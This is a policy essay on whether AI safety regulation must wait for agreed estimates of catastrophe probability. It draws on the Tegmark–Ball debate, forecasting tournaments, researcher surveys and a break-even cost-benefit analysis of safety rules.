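# Does AI safety regulation require agreed estimates of catastrophe probability?

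## The question and the debate behind it

AI safety regulation consists of the laws and official rules governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The hardest part concerns catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. AI has never caused a catastrophe, so anyone who wants a rule to prevent one has to argue from what might happen rather than from past cases. People who work on AI disagree enormously about how likely a catastrophe is.

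People in this debate often state their view as a "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or ends its control over its own future. They tend to quote the number without a date, a definition of doom or any assumption about what governments will do in the meantime. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* reports that the mean estimate among surveyed AI researchers is about 14%, while some people are almost certain of doom and others put it at zero. The essay compares this to a roomful of cardiologists who study the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere between 0.1% and 99%, which would make most people start to doubt the cardiologists' judgment.

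The question is whether regulation has to wait until these people agree. If legislators can justify a safety rule only once everyone shares an estimate of the risk, the present disagreement blocks any rule, and the urgent task is to narrow it. But if they can justify a rule to people whose estimates stay far apart, they can start drafting without settling the dispute. Waiting also favors people with low estimates, because developers may go ahead as long as there is no rule, which is roughly what those people wanted. They can reply that a bad rule is hard to get rid of once it has passed.

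One proposal for avoiding the disagreement is to require developers to demonstrate safety before they proceed. This is a form of prior approval, under which nobody may build or sell a product until an authority accepts the evidence for it. It would apply mainly to frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Its supporters expect clearly safe systems to pass quickly and dangerous ones to wait. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), defended the idea in a late 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. The debate shows the idea's appeal and most of its difficulties.

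### The Statement on Superintelligence

The debate grew out of a petition that a politically mixed group of public figures released on 22 October 2025 (O'Brien, 2025, Associated Press). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Tegmark co-founded and leads, organised it. According to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), Silicon Valley ignored a similar effort by the institute, a March 2023 letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training.

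This time the signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, by which they meant AI that greatly outperforms every human at essentially every cognitive task. Their one-sentence statement, which Hardin (2026) gives in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who also signed, said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

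People who say that regulation must wait for consensus want experts to agree before a rule is adopted, whereas the signatories want them to agree before a rule is removed. Experts may be equally divided in both cases, but developers may build during the debate under the first approach and not under the second.

The organisers ran their own poll on public support. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or never, depending on how one reads the option, while 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Tegmark used this poll in the debate to claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to count everyone outside the 5%, but not supporting the status quo is a much weaker position than supporting a prohibition.

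Ball objected within days. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the exchange. Ball wrote that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" condition bothered him because he could not see how the research needed to prove safety would proceed under a prohibition. Tegmark answered that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball thought child labour was far easier to legislate about, and said that he and Tegmark also disagreed about the nature of intelligence.

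### What each man proposed

Liron Shapira moderated the conversation and released it on his AI risk podcast, Doom Debates, on 21 November 2025 as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, released it in December as *Superintelligence*, with an introduction by its host, Nathan Labenz, who had signed the Statement.

Ball had called the definition of superintelligence too nebulous to put in a statute, but Tegmark said a law would not need the word. It would name harms that society refuses to accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government, and any company whose system could plausibly cause them would have to show that it will not. The company would write a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting), and independent experts with no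 money at stake would judge it, much as regulators judge a new drug. He pictured four classes of system, with very easy requirements for the lowest and demanding ones for the highest. He predicted that this regime would bring a "golden age" of new medical treatments, autonomous vehicles and productivity. He expected only the race to superintelligence to slow noticeably, because nobody could yet make a safety case for it, and he was content to wait 20 years for one. He would settle at first for a single requirement that companies make a good quantitative case, before launch, that a system will not overthrow the government.

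Ball, now at the Foundation for American Innovation, had helped draft America's AI Action Plan, the central document of federal AI strategy. He thought requiring prior approval was very burdensome and, for AI, premature. He argued that such regimes lock in their designers' assumptions about the world, and he thought one for AI could end up worse for safety as well as for innovation. He wanted standards to come from experience. Companies would release a technology, courts would deal with demonstrated harms through liability (a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened), and governments would turn the lessons into formal standards over a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, Ball said it might. He also conceded that liability is no help if everyone is dead, and not much help if a pandemic does more damage than any company could pay for, so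 extreme risks are a classic case for some other kind of public policy.

By this point Ball and Tegmark had moved some way from the Statement. Ball remarked that Tegmark was describing a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark agreed that he had taken it from how governments treat other technologies. The change matters because a panel of experts can accept a safety case without agreement across the wider field, which the Statement's first condition requires.

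Tegmark's golden age also depends on being able to tell useful tools from superintelligence, and Ball doubted that there is a line between them. He expects that by about 2030 there will be a system that has largely solved mathematics, reasons about law better than any lawyer and speeds up AI research itself, without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. Many people would call that system superintelligent, so a regulator following Tegmark's plan might well put it in the slowest class, which would delay some of the new treatments.

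### The two numbers

About an hour into *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira suggested that the crux was what Tegmark and Ball each expected to happen if policy stayed as it was. He asked Ball for the probability that, with no further regulation, events would end in a runaway superintelligence that it was too late to control. Ball asked whether doom meant human extinction. Shapira widened the definition to include anything on that scale, such as the death of half the population and a return to living in caves.

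Ball replied that his figure for AI systems taking control of the world and killing large numbers of people was very low, below 1%, "0.01% or something like that". This figure is unreliable, since according to the Cognitive Revolution's introduction, Ball later wrote on Twitter that he had made it up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. He also said in the debate that other bad outcomes from AI seemed far more plausible to him, and that he works on those a lot.

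Tegmark put the probability that humans lose control of superintelligence at "definitely over 90%" if there continues to be nothing like a drug regulator for AI, so that companies can legally launch superintelligence and worry about lawsuits afterwards. He later repeated the condition and called himself quite optimistic, because he expects both China and the United States to stop anyone from building what they cannot control. His unconditional p(doom), if he has one, must then be lower than 90%, perhaps by a lot.

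Ball and Tegmark clearly disagree by a lot, but their figures are a poor measure of how much. Tegmark's 90% is 9,000 times Ball's 0.01%, yet they were estimating somewhat different events. Ball's involved mass killing, while Tegmark's required only the loss of control. Shapira then summed up the gap as "0.1% versus 90%", which multiplied Ball's figure by ten, and neither guest corrected him.

### Does policy follow from the number?

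In his closing remarks, Shapira said that the two men's recommendations were "totally downstream" of their p(doom), and that if both put it at 25%, they would start to come up with similar policies. If he is right, the prospects for regulation without agreement on that probability are poor, because the disagreement about policy comes from the disagreement about probability.

This argument has some merit. Ball complained that nobody has shown that prior approval is worth the burden it imposes, and whether a precaution is justified depends partly on how likely the harm is. His complaint would be harder to defend if the probability of catastrophe were 25%.

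Ball's own record fits the theory less well. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill about AI models that might help to cause cyber or biological disasters. Then the AI company OpenAI released o1, a model capable of step-by-step reasoning, and performance in biology and cyber tasks rose sharply. Ball concluded that the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, even if still low, had risen by a large fraction, and a year after SB 1047 he supported SB 53, a more tailored bill. So a probability did change his mind about a law, but it was the probability of one particular harm, which he reached by steps he could trace from the model to a virus in a laboratory. He evidently still disagreed with Tegmark about extinction, and he didn't need to settle that disagreement to support the bill.

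He also gave a reason for resisting prior approval that has little to do with how dangerous he thinks AI is. He said he would not support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote in public on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world, but the results of such a law would not worry him much. He worries that a real regulator would answer to unions and other interested parties, and would end up blocking a beneficial model because it displaces jobs. Someone with a p(doom) of 25% could share that fear. Labenz is close to an example. He signed the Statement and cannot see any argument that would bring his own p(doom) below 1%. Yet he dislikes the idea of a drug-style regulator for AI, and says only that he might reluctantly accept one if there were no better option.

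In an interview that Robert Wiblin has summarised, Ball put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, so his low p(doom) does not come from thinking that superintelligence is a fantasy. He still judged most current proposals for governing it premature. He disagrees with Tegmark about what such a system would be like, how much warning people would get, and how well a government agency would regulate it. A single p(doom) combines the first two questions and omits the third.

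### Two claims to test

The proposal to make developers demonstrate safety rests on two claims that are easily confused. The first is that legislators can justify safety regulation without agreed probabilities of catastrophe. The second is that placing the burden of proof on developers is a way of doing this. The burden of proof determines which side must supply the evidence and which side loses if the evidence is inadequate.

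Regulation may be possible without agreed probabilities, and a burden on developers may still be the wrong tool. For example, Ball had worked in government on rules that make companies screen orders for synthetic genetic material, so that customers cannot order the materials to make a pathogen, and in the debate Tegmark praised the administration for taking biosecurity seriously. The two could both welcome that work even though their stated probabilities of catastrophe differ by a factor of thousands. But such screening doesn't restrict what AI developers release, so agreement about it is only weak evidence that people this far apart could agree on a rule that might delay a frontier model for 20 years.

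A burden of proof might also hide the disagreement rather than avoid it. Tegmark would apply his rule to systems that "plausible experts" think could cause harm, and would have other experts decide whether the remaining harms are "small enough to be acceptable". Somebody has to choose those experts and set the threshold, and a person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01% may choose very differently from one who puts it at 90%.

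Ball accepted the idea of a burden of proof, but he said that every top-down regulatory system should carry a high one and that advocates of such a system for AI had not met it. When the evidence is inadequate, Tegmark would decide against the developer, and Ball would decide against the would-be regulator. The evidence is currently inadequate on both sides, so the outcome depends almost entirely on which side has to supply it.

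## What estimates of catastrophe probability rest on

Ball made up his 0.01% on the spot. Other people have spent months on their estimates, and researchers have collected thousands more through surveys, but the estimates still differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Anyone who wants regulation to wait for agreement presumably expects these differences to shrink. Whether they shrink depends on what the estimates are based on.

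### The tournament of 2022

The most elaborate attempt to bring forecasters together was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters (skilled forecasters, usually trained to weigh evidence and avoid bias) estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports the results. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less, and a quarter gave estimates too small to tell from zero on the paper's graph.

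Few of the tournament's participants changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others. In a follow-up study, the institute found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. New facts about AI may therefore not produce a consensus, because people who disagree about how the world works can interpret the same facts differently. But AI has changed greatly since 2022, so the tournament is weak evidence of what the same people would say now.

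The form of the question can matter even more than who answers it. The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, and *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, discusses the results. The graduates' median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2% when they answered in percentages. A second survey mentioned some unlikely events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

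titotal blames anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain answer to drift towards whatever number a person has just heard. The anchor could work in either direction. Lightning might make people think of tiny probabilities, but a request for a percentage might make them think of numbers above 1%, since people rarely use percentages for anything less likely. Experts may be less suggestible than the public, though surveys of experts usually produce percentages too.

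### What AI researchers answer

The research group AI Impacts has run four large surveys of AI researchers since 2016. Their best-known question is how likely it is that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or cause "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

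AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Of the researchers, 51% gave at least 10%. Their answers varied widely, with a quarter at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

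AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, of which it analysed 1,580. With a response rate of 10%, the people who answered could easily differ from those who didn't, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised about the survey series. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, thinks critics underrate them, and she wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 to correct misunderstandings about the method before the new results came out. Portfolio notes that the sample probably also contains too few people from the frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the academic venues from which AI Impacts drew its names.

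Another part of the survey gives more reason for doubt. AI Impacts asked researchers when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, and their answer was 2042. When it asked about the automation of every occupation, their answer was 2098. It's hard to see why jobs should take 56 years longer than the tasks they consist of, and AI Impacts can't fully explain it either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists this kind of framing effect as a known limitation of expert surveys. If a change of wording can move an answer by 56 years, researchers probably don't have a settled probability of extinction for a survey to collect.

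In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to found modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". But he also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports both remarks.

### No past cases and no theory

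Narayanan and Kapoor would put much more weight on Hinton's second remark than on his first. They think estimates of existential risk from AI are far too unreliable to inform policy, and that putting a guess into numbers makes it seem more authoritative than it is. In their view, a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can generalise from past cases, deduce the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment, and all three approaches fail for AI.

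Generalising requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. Car insurers have an excellent one, the accident records of similar drivers. Choosing a slightly different set of drivers might change their estimate by 20%, which they can tolerate. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can learn from these cases whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

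Events are unprecedented to different degrees. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the idea of superforecasting, points out that even a Greek exit from the eurozone, which looked unique in 2015, belongs to broader classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. So the lack of a perfect precedent doesn't make a forecast worthless. But forecasters have to choose among poor precedents by intuition, and those who choose differently can reach very different estimates.

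Deduction works better for asteroids than for AI. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often a much bigger one will occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an asteroid must be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. There are no comparable data for AI. Some people estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain, but this assumption is shaky, and even a correct estimate would not show whether humans would stay in control.

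Plenty of data would not necessarily fix this. titotal takes a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls follow a regular mathematical pattern, and extends the pattern to a death toll equal to the whole human population. This gives a probability of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number very seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more. If the trend line actually curves down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times too high.

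The remaining basis for these estimates is personal judgment. The tournament's participants wrote down their reasons, which Narayanan and Kapoor found to be speculation that anybody might offer. For example, AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or it might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. It might instead look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

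The blogger Scott Alexander has defended assigning probabilities to unique events against people who object to it in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him, but they argue that these particular estimates of AI catastrophe lack justification, which they accept could change. So even if Alexander is right that giving a p(doom) is legitimate, a legislator still needs a reason to believe any specific estimate.

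### Checking a forecaster's record

People sometimes trust a judgment they can't inspect if the person making it has been right often enough before. Forecasters measure track records with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Scores closer to zero are better, and a 10% forecast scores about −0.11 if the event doesn't happen and −2.30 if it does.

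Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither rule can expose someone who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who make predictions about two separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows and reports the true probability. G also knows it but never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. They ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G.

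F and G differ only when the true probability, p, is below 1%, which is the case for 1% of the events. For those events, G's Brier score is worse by (0.01 − p)² on average. Averaged over all events, the gap is 0.01³/3, or about 0.0000003. On the logarithmic score it is about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025. Luck has a far larger effect, typically moving a single forecast's score by about 0.3 and the average of N forecasts by about 0.3/√N. To reduce the effect of luck to the size of the gap, N has to be on the order of 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, for the logarithmic score and 1/0.01⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score, both more forecasts than any human will ever make.

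A systematic overestimate of very unlikely events is detectable where there are many comparable rare events, as there are for insurers, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that it is "simply empirically undetectable" is too strong. The huge numbers of questions are needed only if F and G predict separate events. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on 99% of them, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. An analyst could also look only at the rare events. Out of 1,000 events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, about five will happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. Nobody has a collection of comparable events for AI catastrophes, so the argument that exaggeration is undetectable depends heavily on the missing reference class and adds less to that problem than the trillion figure suggests.

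The logarithmic score may also push estimates up. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, which later forecasts can't offset, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster who finds a wide range of values plausible will sensibly report the higher end. They also suspect that AI research attracts people who already believe AI will change the world, and that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in AI safety circles. titotal suggests misplaced humility as another cause. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes might give a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years to avoid sounding overconfident, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

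Estimates can also be too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who survives one stage is probably stronger than he looked, which makes him more likely to survive the next. People who multiply the probabilities of a series of steps to show that AI catastrophe is unlikely can make the same mistake.

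### What the numbers are still good for

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who reject probabilities still make claims about the future, but in vaguer language. A "negligible" risk might mean 1% to one reader and one in a billion to another. This is true, though Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people also interpret the same number very differently. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts.

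Stated probabilities limit how far people can consistently revise their views after an event, so two people can identify events that would bring their views closer together without accepting each other's estimates of catastrophe. Suppose one person puts the probability of AI-caused extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will soon help someone shut down the US power grid for a day, and the second thinks there is an 80% chance. If it happens, the first person's estimate of extinction can rise as much as a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, without contradicting their earlier estimates. The second person's can rise only to 12.5%, because they already thought the attack was likely.

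Forecasts can also track a changing danger. In December 2021 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45% by 28 January and reached 70% on 11 February, when some newspapers were still arguing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example reflects well on forecasting, but unlike this one, a forecast of extinction by 2100 can't draw on precedents or be checked within weeks.

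The two sides disagree less than they appear to about forecasting nearer events. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasting AI's progress and its economic effects, since forecasters can build a track record on such questions. They warn only that the questions must be about something that matters. For example, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity as performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

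### Whether a state may act on a contested number

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to a government acting on a forecast of AI risk that the forecaster couldn't explain, even if the forecast were accurate. They hold that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly limits what they and their users can do, so it owes them an explanation they could accept.

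Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions, who must justify their estimates and answer the suspicion that these are too high, while opponents of restrictions don't have to show that the estimates aren't too low. Ball would also decide against the regulator when the evidence is inadequate.

The principle is attractive, but it leads to this conclusion only if restrictions are the one kind of imposition that matters. Someone who fears being killed by a frontier model can also complain that developers are exposing them to danger based on the controversial belief that the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this exposure is the developers' doing rather than the state's. That position is respectable, but no forecast could confirm or refute it, because it is about what governments are responsible for.

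A reader who commented under the essay made a simpler objection. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policies restricting AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but they can't know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection works well against "unnecessary", which is a claim about how large the risk is. It works less well against "likely to increase", because people can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing the starting level. A doctor can tell a patient that smoking will raise the risk of lung cancer without knowing what the risk is now. But Narayanan and Kapoor would still need evidence about the direction, which they left for a later essay. They also remark that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, and it is difficult to see how they could say so without some idea of a reasonable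 figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also a problem for people who want to delay regulation until there is an agreed estimate. If no method can establish the probability of catastrophe, a legislature that waits for agreement will probably wait indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that help across a range of estimates, so they don't call for this delay.

### Whether two figures concern the same event

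People often compare p(doom) figures that describe different things. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI behave as people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* reports that this was his personal view and that he considered the risk from current models low. The summary at the top of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes the figure to Anthropic "researchers" and changes the period to "this decade", which is about six years shorter.

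Surveys differ just as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered over several rounds and could revise their answers. They considered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used a much more demanding definition of catastrophe when it surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and experts, as reported in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors put the probability at 60–80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group said that too little is known to estimate it.

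| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey of 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| Experts in the Delphi study, 2025 | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
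| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Nordic researchers, 2026 | Extinction, or comparable permanent loss of control | 2050 | From low to 60–80% |

Three of these rows contain a figure of about 10%, but the figures hardly support each other. A person could assign a probability of 10% to the Delphi study's kind of disaster and one in a million to Hubinger's without contradicting themselves.

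Assumptions about policy are harder to spot because people often leave them out. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the AI Impacts median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The survey question covered disempowerment as well as death, and it did not include the condition "if we keep building it". Such a condition might change the answers a lot. When organisers of a public event at Harvard added the word "unimpeded" to an adapted version of the question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to the audience, which had chosen to attend, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the added word.

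The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a better way to ask for estimates, in which forecasters answer some questions both with and without the assumption that AI progress is rapid. Assuming rapid progress, experts gave about a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median forecast was that the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies would stay roughly the same.

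The same method would help with regulation, where a single p(doom) can be misleading. One person might expect a 50% chance of catastrophe if governments do nothing and 5% if they regulate, and be 80% sure that they will regulate. That person's overall p(doom) is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%. Another might think regulation makes no difference and put the chance at 14% either way. Their p(doom) is the same, but only the first has a reason to want regulation, and it is a strong one. A commenter under Hanania's article also suggests that some optimists may be counting on governments to restrict AI. If so, citing their low estimates as a reason not to regulate is circular.

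Tegmark avoided this problem by attaching a condition to his 90%. But even a conditional estimate needs a clear idea of what doing nothing would mean, and another commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that we have a clear idea of this for AI. A world without climate policy is fairly easy to imagine because factory owners have no commercial reason to cut carbon emissions, whereas AI companies have a commercial reason to make their systems controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions. It is therefore hard to say how much safety work would happen without regulation.

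It is also hard to tell from such estimates whether a rule would help, because governments might restrict AI mainly when it looks dangerous. A forecaster could then expect catastrophe more often in futures with restrictions than in those without, even if every restriction made people safer.

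## When people with different estimates can back the same rule

Two people who put the chance of rain at 30% and 90% may both take an umbrella, because carrying one is little trouble and both think rain is likely enough to justify it. Similarly, Ball, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, and Tegmark, who puts it at over 90%, could support the same safety rule if its benefits justified its burdens at both estimates. Whether any rule meets that condition depends on how burdensome it is and how well it works.

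### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of catastrophe without a rule, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, r the share of the risk that the rule removes, and C what the rule costs over the same period. The rule lowers the probability by r × p, so its expected benefit is p × r × L. This benefit equals the cost at the break-even probability:

p* = C / (r × L)

Anyone who weighs only expected costs and benefits should support the rule if their p is above p* and oppose it if their p is below. They need to know only which side of p* their p is on, not its exact value.

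An example shows how much people's estimates can differ while still supporting the same rule. Suppose the catastrophe kills everyone in the United States, 340 million people, and each life is worth $10 million, roughly the value US agencies use to judge safety regulations. The loss is then $3.4 quadrillion. A rule that removes a tenth of the risk breaks even at a catastrophe probability of about 0.003% if it costs $10 billion, 0.03% if it costs $100 billion, and 3% if it costs $10 trillion, about a third of annual US economic output.

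Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01% would pay up to $34 billion for a rule this effective, so they would back only the $10 billion rule. Someone at 90% would back all three, because they would pay up to $306 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Both would back any such rule that costs less than $34 billion, and their disagreement matters more as the cost rises. A law that makes companies publish their safety plans probably costs less than $34 billion. Tegmark is willing to wait 20 years for superintelligence, a delay that would almost certainly cost far more if the technology is as useful as he and Ball expect.

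The numbers are rough. They leave out everyone abroad and all future generations, and the $10 million comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, which may be a poor guide to the value of saving a whole country. But L would have to be almost 300 times larger for someone whose estimate is 0.01% to support the $10 trillion rule.

Regulators can sometimes reason this way without any probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) imagines a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so the regulator can go ahead. Sunstein thinks the method fails when the range is too wide, for example if a technology might do anything from no harm to wiping out humanity, and its benefits are just as uncertain.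 Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for situations where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. If AI is like this, a person can still compare their own p(doom) with p*, but a legislator who trusts nobody's p(doom) needs another way to choose.

### If the rule might not work

The share of the risk that a rule removes matters as much as its cost. The table shows the break-even probability for rules of different cost and effectiveness, assuming the same illustrative loss.

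| Cost of the rule | Removes 10% of the risk | Removes 1% | Removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| $100 billion | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| $10 trillion | 3% | 29% | Never worth it |

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01% would support the $10 billion rule only if it removed at least 3% of the risk, while someone who puts it at 90% would support the rule even if it removed three millionths. The first person would reject the $10 trillion rule however well it was designed, because eliminating the risk entirely is worth only $340 billion to them.

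A rule that removes none of the risk has no break-even probability, because it wastes money however likely catastrophe is. If a rule adds to the risk, a higher p(doom) is a reason to oppose it more strongly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to add to the risk, and Ball thought prior approval might. If Tegmark persuaded all three that the probability of catastrophe was 90%, but they still thought restrictions added to the risk, they would have more reason to oppose his plan than before. Shapira's suggestion that people with the same p(doom) would favour similar policies therefore holds only if they also agree about what the policies do.

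Support from people with low estimates is also fragile. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01% and thinks a rule removes a tenth of the risk expects the rule to lower that probability by one in 100,000. If the rule also has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps by leaving the most advanced AI to a less careful country, the benefit disappears, and it's hard to see how anyone could rule out such a small side effect. Someone at 90% expects the same rule to lower the probability by nine percentage points and can ignore the side effect.

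### Huge losses and tiny probabilities

The formula divides by L, so a large enough loss can make the break-even probability arbitrarily small. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely his existence is, because the loss from wrongly not believing is infinite. Some people regard extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it prevents every future life. If 10 quadrillion people would otherwise live, and each life is worth $10 million, the $10 trillion rule breaks even at a probability of one in a billion. Many activities might have a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity, so a government that reasoned this way could justify almost any restriction.

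The problem largely disappears if L covers only people now alive. For the 340 million Americans in the example, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe justifies spending at most $340,000 on a rule that reduces that chance by a tenth. People who care about future generations will find it arbitrary to leave them out. If they are counted, a one-in-a-billion chance that AI kills everyone can justify a rule. But an equally small chance that the rule kills everyone, for example by delaying a vaccine, can then justify rejecting it, and nobody knows how to compare two chances that small.

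Narayanan and Kapoor have a second worry that doesn't involve infinities. They point out that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would make drastic measures look reasonable, including a halt to AI development. They think it would be very unwise to take such measures based on a number with no method behind it. In the example, moving from 0.01% to 1% raises the value of the rule from $34 billion to $3.4 trillion. But 1% is not a Pascalian probability, and people routinely insure their homes against less likely events. If the 1% were well founded, the drastic measures would be much harder to dismiss. So this second worry is about whether anyone can justify the 1%, and a large loss makes an error in that number more harmful.

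### Planning for the worst case

A legislator who distrusts all the probability estimates could look only at the outcomes. One rule for doing this, called maximin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, gives an example in which option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Most people with no idea of the probabilities would surely choose B, but some would choose A if they knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million.

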